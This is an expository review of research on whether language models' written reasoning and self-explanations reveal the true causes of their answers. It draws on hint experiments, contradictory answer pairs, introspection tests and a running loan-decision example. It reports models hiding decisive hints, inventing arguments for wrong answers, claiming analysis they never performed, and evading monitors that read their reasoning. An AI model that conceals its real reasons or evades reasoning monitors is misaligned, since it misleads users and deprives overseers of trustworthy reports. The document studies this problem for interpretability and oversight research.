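When a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The chains of thought that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

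Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its reasoning and so disclose more. The disclosure rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer.

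These experiments show that written reasoning can omit a decisive influence, but not that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test overstates unfaithfulness because it treats an incomplete account as a false one. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought flagged as unfaithful counted as faithful on other tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also reports that a hint can change the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it, much as the postcode did in the loan example. This is a reasonable argument that the written reasoning affects the answer, but the loan applicant still wouldn't learn from it that her postcode mattered.

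### Contradictory answers without a hint

A planted hint is artificial, so researchers have also looked for omissions in the reasoning models write for ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" in separate conversations. The correct answer to one question in each pair is yes, and to the other, no.

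Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. Each argument seems reasonable on its own, but the two contradict each other. The researchers think the model was biased towards "no" on this kind of question and produced an argument to fit.

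The study tested 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model's answers to similar questions also had to lean towards yes or no overall, in the direction of the wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

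The contradictions might arise innocently if a change of wording leads a model to recall different facts. In many flagged pairs, the model gave different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. But in a median of 18% of flagged pairs, it used the same facts and argued differently, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers also found that the model's activations partly reflected the lean before the reasoning began.

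Extra reasoning didn't always help. When the researchers raised Claude's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, the rate went up slightly. With the higher limit, Claude invented reasons for answering yes or no to some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. For one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination of the constraints had ruled out every n above 1. The text contains no such examination, so the written reasoning doesn't establish the answer. In all three pairs of models compared, the one trained to reason at length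 took such shortcuts less often.

Written reasoning can omit part of a decision without containing a contradiction or a false statement. Karvonen and colleagues applied their automated search for unexpected behaviour to a reasoning model and found responses to everyday prompts in which the reasoning named no wrong cause but left out important parts of the decision.

### Why the rates differ so much

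Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to disclose its reasons 75% of the time in Anthropic's study and 0.04% of the time in the study of contradictory pairs. The rates differ partly because Anthropic counted only the cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs, including the great majority in which nothing seems to have gone wrong.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with hints like Anthropic's added. With five types of hint, that came to 29,880 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and in 3,115 of those the reasoning did not acknowledge it. Models therefore failed to acknowledge the hint in 30% of the cases where it changed their answer, but a reader would meet a hidden influence in only about 10% of all runs.

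| Study | What counts as a failure | Out of | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning doesn't mention the hint | Answers that the hint changed | 75% and 61% |
| Young | Reasoning doesn't acknowledge the hint | Answers that the hint changed | 10% to 60% |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Contradictory answers that fit a lean towards yes or no | All pairs of questions | 0.04% to 13% |
| Han and colleagues | Incoherence, or no change, after an inserted flaw | Problems on which the flaw opposed the model's own conclusion | 27% to 74% |

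Newer models generally acknowledged hints more often in Young's test than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 did in Anthropic's. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, released in December 2025, acknowledged the hint in 90% of the cases where it affected the answer. ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash had the lowest rate, at 40%. Model size made little difference. Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as stolen answers (79%), and least often acknowledged a claim that they had given a certain answer in an earlier conversation (36%).

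The improvement is partly due to differences in measurement, though. R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 75% in Young's. Young points out that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and that his judge, another language model, used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

The scoring method alone can change a faithfulness score substantially. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 74% of them. Adding a panel of language models for the unclear cases raised this to 83%. A stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, which gave 70%. For hints from a professor, the panel method gave 97% and the stricter judge 54%, because reasoning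 often mentions the professor's opinion and then presents the answer as the model's own conclusion. One Qwen model ranked first under one method and seventh under another.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that models mentioned the hint far more often when they had more room to write, as much as 90% of the time in some settings. It attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight limits on length.

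Users may see hints acknowledged less often than these figures suggest, because models can mention a hint in their reasoning and leave it out of the reply. In Young's data, a keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Newer commercial models still follow planted hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Their acknowledgment rates are harder to interpret because developers usually show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, which could omit a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

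### Tasks too long for a single pass

Written reasoning is more likely to help produce the answer when the model can't do the task without it. A network computes each token in a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones below it. This limits how many steps the network can carry out in a row when each depends on the last. Later tokens can use the activations for earlier ones, but only in layers above those that produced them, so the limit still applies. In the usual design, only the written token goes back to the bottom layer. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers can carry out, the model must therefore write down intermediate results. For example, if a network could manage 20 such steps per token, a calculation of 1,000 steps would need at least 50 passes through the layers.

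Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They think reading a model's reasoning gives people an opportunity to catch dangerous plans, but they call that opportunity fragile and ask developers to consider how changes in training and design might affect it.

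The argument helps explain why planted hints so often go unmentioned. Copying an answer from a hint takes very few steps, so a model can do it without writing about it. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought, and suggests that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid revealing its real reasoning. But even in a long task, some influences can take very few steps. The bank's model might need to write out a complicated affordability calculation, yet the postcode could still tip the result in a single pass. So when a model has to write out its reasoning, the text is better evidence of how the calculation went than of everything that influenced the result.

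A harder question doesn't always require more written steps. Anthropic found that models tended to mention hints less often on its harder questions, but a multiple-choice question can be hard just because it requires rare knowledge. The puzzles that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used do require more dependent steps as they get longer, and the results were mixed. The larger model's answers depended on its written steps about equally at every length, while the smaller model's depended on them much less as the puzzles grew longer. These results show that lengthening a task isn't enough to make a model rely on its written steps. They don't refute the argument, though, because six lookups may still be few enough for a network to do some of them without the text.

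Even when information has to pass through a model's written reasoning, a reader might not recognize it there. In some tests, newer models have also been better at evading monitors that read their reasoning.

The protection weakens as models do more in each pass. A network with more layers, or one that has learned to combine several steps into one, can complete longer calculations before it writes anything. For example, Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out the steps, while a weaker model might need to write them down.

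Designers can also add steps without adding layers. In a network with recurrent depth, the same group of layers runs several times before the network produces a token. Each round passes its intermediate results to the next as activations, which are lists of numbers, so some of the work that a chain of thought would otherwise do never appears as words.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses recurrent depth, and OpenAI found that its reasoning is harder to monitor. One reply is that the model's depth is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which was released in 2023. If so, very long calculations must still go through the text. In the example above, doubling the steps per token would reduce the minimum from 50 passes to 25, and a monitor would still have plenty to read.

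The reply and OpenAI's finding may both be correct, because the reply is about how much the model could do silently and the finding is about how much a monitor could learn from what the model wrote. A factor of two matters most for tasks near the limit, which a model could previously finish only by writing something down and can now finish in one pass. Letting a postcode influence a loan decision was probably never near that limit, so a bank can't count on the length of the task to make any of these models mention the postcode in its written reasoning.

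## Does a model have access to the causes of its own answers?

Even when the written reasoning leaves out the postcode, the loan officer can ask the model afterwards why it refused the loan. Researchers disagree about whether the model uses activations left over from the decision to write its explanation, or infers a likely reason from the visible text, as an outsider would.

### Who the model has to beat

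A person knows that she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while other people have to judge from her expression or ask her. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, and defines the term strictly for language models. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if its internal states encode the fact and it can use those states, but an observer who has only its input and output text can't reliably recover the fact.

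Other definitions assume a better-informed observer, and the choice of observer often determines the result. Suppose the bank's model correctly reports that the postcode led to a refusal. A loan officer who has read only that application couldn't have known this, so the model has an advantage over her. Another language model that had studied thousands of the bank model's decisions might have noticed the same pattern, in which case the bank's model would have no advantage over it. The analyst who resubmits the application with a different postcode measures the effect directly, so a self-report could hardly be more accurate than her result.

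*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), by Siyuan Song and colleagues, proposes that a self-report must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same effort or less. The bank's model could still meet this standard, because the officer asks only one question while the analyst needs many runs.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' own explanations had an advantage over explanations from other models. By either of these stricter standards, that is weak evidence of privileged access, because the other models had not learned from the behavior of the model they were explaining.

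### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about replies they hadn't yet given, such as whether their next number in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of their reply would be. The model had to answer at once, without a chain of thought. The researchers then gave it the original prompt in a separate conversation and checked the prediction against its reply. They compared the model with a demanding observer, a generally stronger model that had trained on the same kind of examples.

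Before training, the models predicted their own answers about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test for privileged access, they then trained GPT-4o to predict a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using as many examples as Llama had received about itself. Llama's predictions of its own answers were still 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's.

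A model might predict its own behaviour by memorizing facts about its habits, but those facts would go out of date if the habits changed. Binder and colleagues therefore changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself, and its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a related result, in which models' descriptions of their current behaviour were more accurate than the fixed answers they had been trained on.

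Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked whether its answer would be even may compute the answer internally and then check it. The model would then know what it would answer, but not why. Self-simulation could still help with explanations. If the bank's model could simulate its decision on the same application with a different postcode, it could discover the postcode's influence. But the smallest-change test required this kind of simulation, and the models that Mayne and colleagues tested mostly failed it. Binder's models also failed to predict their own replies when those were long, such as stories, and their training didn't improve other kinds of self-knowledge.

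### Planting a thought and asking about it

Lindsey (2026) tested access to internal states more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a method called concept injection. To obtain a pattern for "all caps", he recorded Claude's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. He then added the pattern to Claude's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

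The visible prompt is the same with and without the injection, so an observer who reads only the prompt can't tell which trials had one. Claude also reported the injection before the pattern had affected anything it wrote, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of roughly zero.

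Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state changed. If a model says it is a language model because its developers trained it to say so, its report is accurate but not grounded. The state must also influence the report internally, so a report that relies on the model rereading its earlier output doesn't count. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own. If researchers stimulate the activations for "love" and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the stimulation may just have made that word more likely. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

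Another of his experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can explain an answer. He inserted the word "bread" as Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude disowned it as an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations that came before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. So Claude's account of its reply depended partly on its earlier activations, as a faithful explanation would require. But the account was false, since Claude had never chosen the word.

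Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail, that they meet nothing like these injections in ordinary use, and that any further detail in their reports may be made up. Training can make detection far more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study in which a model learned to detect 95.5% of injections, with no false alarms, and to name 71.2% of the concepts, none of which were in its training data. A later paper, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it says the injection occurred. These results make it hard to doubt that a model's activations causally affect its reports. But an injected thought is a large, artificial disturbance, and a postcode that tips a decision may change the activations much less.

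### Training models to describe their internals

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about a model's computation, using established interpretability methods to produce the correct answers. One task was to predict what the model would output if researchers replaced some of its activations with those from another sentence. For example, copying activations from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" might change the output from France to Italy. Another task was to predict how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. The table gives the share of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were exactly right.

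| Task | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

In the remaining task, the models had to describe what kind of text activates a given internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. With only 0.8% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores when describing its own features. Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its final scores with the same amount of data, and its final scores were lower than Llama's.

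Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a simpler explanation. Every network represents information in its own internal format, so a model given one of its own features can use it directly, while another model must first learn to translate it. On their account, the advantage comes from how networks are designed and requires no special ability to look inward.

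Li and colleagues' own results support this reading for the feature task. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the model, described the features just as well as the model itself, scoring 77.0 against 76.2 on a 100-point scale. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two formats.

A shared format explains the hint result less well, because in that task the explaining model receives only text and has no activations to translate. Qwen may have done better because it could work out its own answer to the question without the hint, while Llama had to guess what Qwen would say. That would again be self-simulation. Qwen's advantage also seems to depend on the task, since Karvonen and colleagues' broader test found none.

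### Where an outsider does as well

A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, and it usually gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. These probabilities directly measure what the model has learned about grammar. Researchers can also ask the model which sentence is grammatical. If models could consult their own knowledge, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) found no such advantage beyond what similarity between models would produce.

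Song and colleagues reached a similar result about sampling temperature, which controls how often the software selects less probable tokens. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) had described a case in which Google's Gemini correctly judged its own temperature. It treated this as a modest form of introspection, because the temperature had affected the text on which Gemini based its judgement.

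Song and colleagues asked models to write a sentence and then report their own temperature setting. The models mostly reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting was, and a low one after a "factual" sentence. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and another model that saw the same prompt and sentence did equally well. The models were judging the style of the text, which any reader can do without access to the model's internal workings.

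Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who had divided sentences into two groups according to a measurement of a model's activations. The model learned from examples to predict which group a new sentence belonged to, apparently by monitoring its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them, and it predicted the groups at least as well as the model did. When they based the groups on a measurement unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model was barely more accurate than if it had always guessed the larger group.

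They also re-examined a test of whether models can report how strongly they hold a belief. For example, a model that had learned that the capital of France is Paris might read in the prompt that it is Rome. The model then had to predict which of three categories its internal support for the learned answer fell into. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a classifier that received only the representations of "France" and "Rome".

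Aoki and colleagues studied whether models can control their internal states, which is a different ability from reporting them. The models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score, but weren't told that the score came from their activations. The activations drifted in much the same way even when the scores were random. Some settings showed significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent.

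These negative results show that passing a test is poor evidence of access when the model can guess the answer from the text. They apply less to tests like Lindsey's, where the text contains no clue.

### A general alarm or a report about the inside

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection involves privileged access, but they also require self-monitoring. A simple device could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in some layer became unusually large. Its reports would be accurate and grounded, yet few people would say the device was monitoring itself. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an injection was also unusual in a general way, so the model's reports might have come from a similar mechanism.

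To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations alone. A model that recognizes injections should report none here. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B first reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting some injections with very few false alarms. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers let the models also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama chose between the options at close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

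Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, so their findings don't directly refute his result. Detecting that something is wrong also can't explain how Claude named the right concept. But the injected pattern may simply have made related words more likely, as in the "love" example. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who repeated the experiment on open models, argue that these models detect that something is wrong but often can't identify the concept and give common words instead.

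This dispute matters less for the loan applicant than for the theory of introspection. If a report reliably named the postcode because the postcode had caused the refusal, she could use it whether or not the model represented its own state as such. An alarm wouldn't help her, because it wouldn't show which detail of her application had led to the refusal.

### Comparing the machinery of choosing and reporting

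A self-report can be accurate by luck, so *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) looks for internal signs that an accurate report is also grounded. It adapts an earlier experiment in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose on behalf of imaginary people with random preferences. In the new version, one character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines. The model is given his choices but not the weights he places on price, noise and three other attributes. Because the weights are random, common sense doesn't help in guessing them.

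The researchers inferred the model's actual weights from its choices and asked it in separate conversations to state them. They used two measures:

decision performance = correlation between the intended weights and the actual weights

faithfulness = correlation between the actual weights and the stated weights

Early in training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.82 on decision performance but only 0.25 on faithfulness. Later in training, it scored 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences even though it was trained only on choices.

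Atkinson and colleagues then removed the effects of training from successive layers. The results suggested that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough for existing mechanisms to put them into words. A second experiment supported this idea. A smaller Qwen model couldn't report its preferences accurately after training on all 40 layers, but it did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

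For their main test, the researchers built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers calculated how much each trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means identical. They also took the parts that mattered most for one task and used only those for the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their behaviour.

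This is the best evidence so far that a model can use some of the same machinery to make choices and to report on them, and the test works without anyone reading the report. The test can't yet certify a particular model, because the two groups' scores overlapped. A model that reports accurately but has low similarity might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator". The preferences were also permanent, so a model could describe them from stored knowledge of its habits, much as a person might say she prefers quiet machines without recalling any one purchase. That knowledge may not explain a single decision, which is what the loan applicant wants to know about.

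*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) checks individual explanations against the model's activations. In one task, a model must name the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*, and it might explain that the director was Ingmar Bergman, who was Swedish. The researchers translated the model's activations into words and looked for Bergman among them. Across four models, when the answer was correct, they found the person or thing named in the explanation 48% to 69% of the time. Finding Bergman in the activations shows that the information was present, but the model might have reached "Sweden" without using it.

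Their other task gives stronger evidence. Models sorted news articles and legal texts into categories and explained their choices, and the researchers erased from the activations each concept the explanation mentioned. If the answer became less probable, they counted the concept as a real influence. For correct answers, between 53% and 96% of the concepts passed this test, depending on the model and the type of text. But a true explanation doesn't show that the model had access to the cause, because someone who read a business article could also guess that business concepts had led to the label "business".

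### A false expert opinion

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether a known cause of a model's answer also affects the computation that produces its explanation. He gave small open models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, with and without a cue saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was (X). Option X was always wrong. He measured the cue's effect by the same subtraction as in the loan example. Even without the cue, three of the models chose X in about 22% of cases. After each answer, the prompt continued "Why did you choose (X)? Because" and the model completed the sentence.

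| Model | Shift towards the wrong answer | Explanations that cited the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | at most 1.8% |

The explanations were limited to 48 tokens, and a few stopped just before they would have mentioned the expert, so longer ones might have cited the expert more often. Even so, the expert influenced the answers far more often than the explanations mentioned that influence.

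The omission has two possible explanations. The computation that writes the explanation may never use the information about the cue. Or it may use the information, perhaps to choose a convincing argument for X, without mentioning it. The text would look the same either way, so Eftekharizadeh examined the activations. He warns against treating four findings as though they were the same:

present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used

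Information about the cue is present in the activations if a researcher can recover it from them. Here, a simple statistical model was enough to account for 94% to 97% of the relevant variation. But the expert's opinion is still in the prompt, so the activations are bound to contain some trace of it.

Researchers attribute an effect to certain parts of the network if those parts seem to carry most of it, but the same parts may matter for writing any fluent sentence. In Qwen3-1.7B, the most important parts carried 1.85 times as much of the effect as randomly chosen parts of the same kind, below the study's threshold of 2.

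The explanation is perturbable if copying activations from the decision into the explanation changes what the model is about to write. Doing this produced a change of 0.194 on the study's scale, but activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option produced a change of 0.189. Almost any activations copied from elsewhere would have had this effect, whatever opinion they encoded.

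A model causally uses information about the cue in its explanation only if changing that information, and nothing else, changes the explanation in the expected direction. To test this, Eftekharizadeh found the pattern in the activations that best tracked which option the expert had named. He erased it at the point where the model gave its answer and measured the change in the probabilities for the first word of the explanation. He then compared this with the change from editing the prompt so that the expert named another option.

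Erasing the pattern had the strongest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, where it moved the probabilities 0.28% as far as editing the prompt did. This effect was tiny but clearly above zero, and larger than the effect of erasing a random pattern with similar statistical properties. Many studies would have reported, on this evidence alone, that the explanation uses the cue.

Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control by scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had named and repeating the procedure. The resulting pattern carried no information about the expert's choice, but erasing it still produced 61% to 76% of the effect. If the figure were 70%, about 0.20 of the 0.28 percentage points would be unrelated to what the expert said. The study's rules, fixed before he looked at the test results, required the control to reproduce less than half of the effect.

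The other models failed differently. Qwen3-1.7B showed no effect, and the effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01%. Llama-3.2-1B passed the test when Eftekharizadeh replaced the pattern instead of erasing it. However, the replacement changed the activations about 3 times as much as one control and 12 times as much as the other, so the size of the edit may explain the result. Changing which option the expert names also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer, so even if the edits had been the same size, a pass could have reflected the agreement instead of the option named.

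Eftekharizadeh concludes that access to the cue is "not established", which is weaker than saying it is absent. Each test changed one simple pattern, in one layer, at one word. He chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover. In the models for which he reports that layer, it was the second or third, close to the original words. A failed test rules out only the route it examined, so the explanation might still draw on the information much later in the network, in a more complicated form, or through several routes at once.

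### An experiment that could decide

The expert's opinion was visible in the prompt, so a model that cited it might only have read it and guessed that it mattered. A decisive experiment needs a cause that leaves no sign in the text and isn't a permanent habit of the model.

Researchers could create one by adapting Lindsey's injections to the loan example. While the bank's model makes its decision, they would alter its activations so that the postcode drives the refusal in half the runs and the applicant's short employment drives it in the other half. They would change each detail in turn to check that the alteration had worked. Then they would stop altering the activations and ask the model why it refused. The application, the answer and the model's weights would be the same in every run, so neither a reader nor another model trained on past decisions could tell the two halves apart better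 than chance, and the model's stored knowledge of its habits wouldn't help. Detecting that something unusual had happened wouldn't be enough, since both kinds of run would be equally unusual.

If the explanations named the right detail more often than chance, the researchers would take the activations left over from the decision and swap them between the two kinds of run. The stated reason should then switch too. The test would still need Eftekharizadeh's controls, including scrambled labels and edits of equal size. It should measure the reason the model writes, since a slight change in the probability of one word may not change the text.

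If the result were negative, the researchers would also have to train a copy of the model to report the cause from the same leftover activations. If the copy succeeded, the information was available but the original didn't use it in its explanations. If the copy also failed, the decision might have left no usable trace. Neither outcome would show what training could achieve in another model or for another kind of cause. Li and colleagues' Qwen model, for example, was poor at predicting the effect of removing a hint until they trained it.

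## Can a network's causes be stated in terms people use?

A postcode is an easy cause to report because it's a single entry on the application form, everyone knows what it is, and the analyst could change it without changing anything else. But the bank's model might also respond to some mixture of job gaps, spending and phrasing that nobody has a name for. It would then be hard for the model to tell the applicant why it refused her, even if it had perfect access to its own computation. Whether a true causal account can be stated in terms people use depends on what they want from an explanation, and on whether anything inside the network corresponds to their concepts.

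### What people want to know when they ask why

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user asks why it isn't an octopus, the number of legs doesn't help, and the right answer is that the program only classifies arthropods.

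The loan applicant's question is ambiguous in the same way. She may want to know why the model refused her instead of approving her, or why it refused her but approved her sister, who earns the same. Income can't explain why the model treated the sisters differently, however much weight the model gives it.

People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and instead select one or two of its many causes. Miller points out that most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops, although the full chain of causes goes back to the Big Bang. Statistics satisfy people less than causes do, so the applicant would learn little from hearing that the bank refuses 70% of people like her. A good explanation also depends on what the listener already knows.

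If people don't expect complete explanations, an explanation isn't flawed just because it leaves out most of a network's computation. But choosing which causes to mention also makes it easy to leave out one that matters, such as the postcode. Miller warns that cognitive biases influence which causes people pick, and a model trained on human writing could well have learned the same biases.

Räz's *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024) replies to Miller that not every explanation is contrastive. Someone can ask how a prediction came about with no alternative in mind, and if the system uses a simple formula with a few variables, an expert can answer in full. Räz agrees that explanations should suit their audience to some extent, but he rejects the idea that an explanation is good whenever the audience likes it.

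In the 2026 paper *Explanation for Whom?*, a developer and a regulator study the same chart of how much each input contributed to a decision, and they disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers usually judge such charts by properties like faithfulness and stability, which concern how the chart relates to the model, not whether it answers the question someone has asked. The paper proposes a single record of each decision that gives a labelled answer to each legitimate question and shows where the answers differ. For the loan, the record might show the applicant what would have changed the decision, and show a regulator whether people from the applicant's postcode fare worse than others with the same finances.

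### Reasons given as beliefs and aims

People usually explain an action by saying what someone believed and wanted. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that such explanations are often enough for judging a machine's decisions too. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. This works even if the computer doesn't literally believe or want anything.

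Zerilli's clearest example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because the wolves in its training pictures usually stood in snow. We can say that it took the snow as a sign of a wolf. Anyone can reject the classification on that explanation alone, without any mention of layers or weights, because snow isn't a feature of wolves.

An explanation in terms people use must be brief enough to understand and must let people predict the system's outputs on new inputs much better than chance. Zerilli doesn't require it to match the computation in detail. He compares it with a town council's explanation that it banned tall buildings to protect the area's parks. Nobody asks for scans of the councillors' brains, and he sees no general reason to hold a machine in the same role to a stricter standard.

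The comparison is less convincing for language models than for the classifiers Zerilli had in mind. He assumes that those classifiers are too simple to have deceptive motives, so people can take their "reasons" in good faith. But a language model can argue persuasively for an answer it copied from a hint, whether or not it has anything like a motive. People also have good reason to believe the husky explanation because researchers tested the classifier.

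Accurate prediction alone can also be too weak a standard for an explanation. Zerilli discusses a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending using age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well even though the tool never received anyone's race. Zerilli considers such an explanation partly misleading but still valuable. However, it would lead someone repairing the tool to look for an input the tool doesn't use.

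He accepts that some cases call for a deeper explanation. One system found that patients with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia. "It believes that asthma lowers the risk" would describe the system accurately and predict its outputs. But the pattern probably exists because doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, and a hospital that didn't know this could give them less care than they need.

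### Measuring the influence of a concept

*Walk the Talk?*, by Katie Matton and colleagues, measures the influence of everyday concepts in a question, such as a person's age or occupation. A second language model identifies the concepts and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed, and the researchers collect 50 answers to each version. They then compare two quantities:

causal effect = average shift in the answer probabilities when the concept changes

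implied effect = share of explanations that cite the concept as an influence

The causal effect extends the subtraction used for the postcode to questions with several possible answers. It is zero if changing the concept makes no difference, and it has no upper limit. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, which ranges from −1 to 1.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man who were helping with a library bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checked the oven temperature. The model had to say which of them was generally incompetent, or that this was undetermined. These are the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

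| Concept | Causal effect | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that both men's actions were open to interpretation. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. His action was just as ambiguous as before, so the ambiguity can't have been the whole reason for the original answer. Matton and colleagues think safety training had made the model cautious about questions that mention social groups. Many people would welcome that caution, but the model didn't mention it in its explanations.

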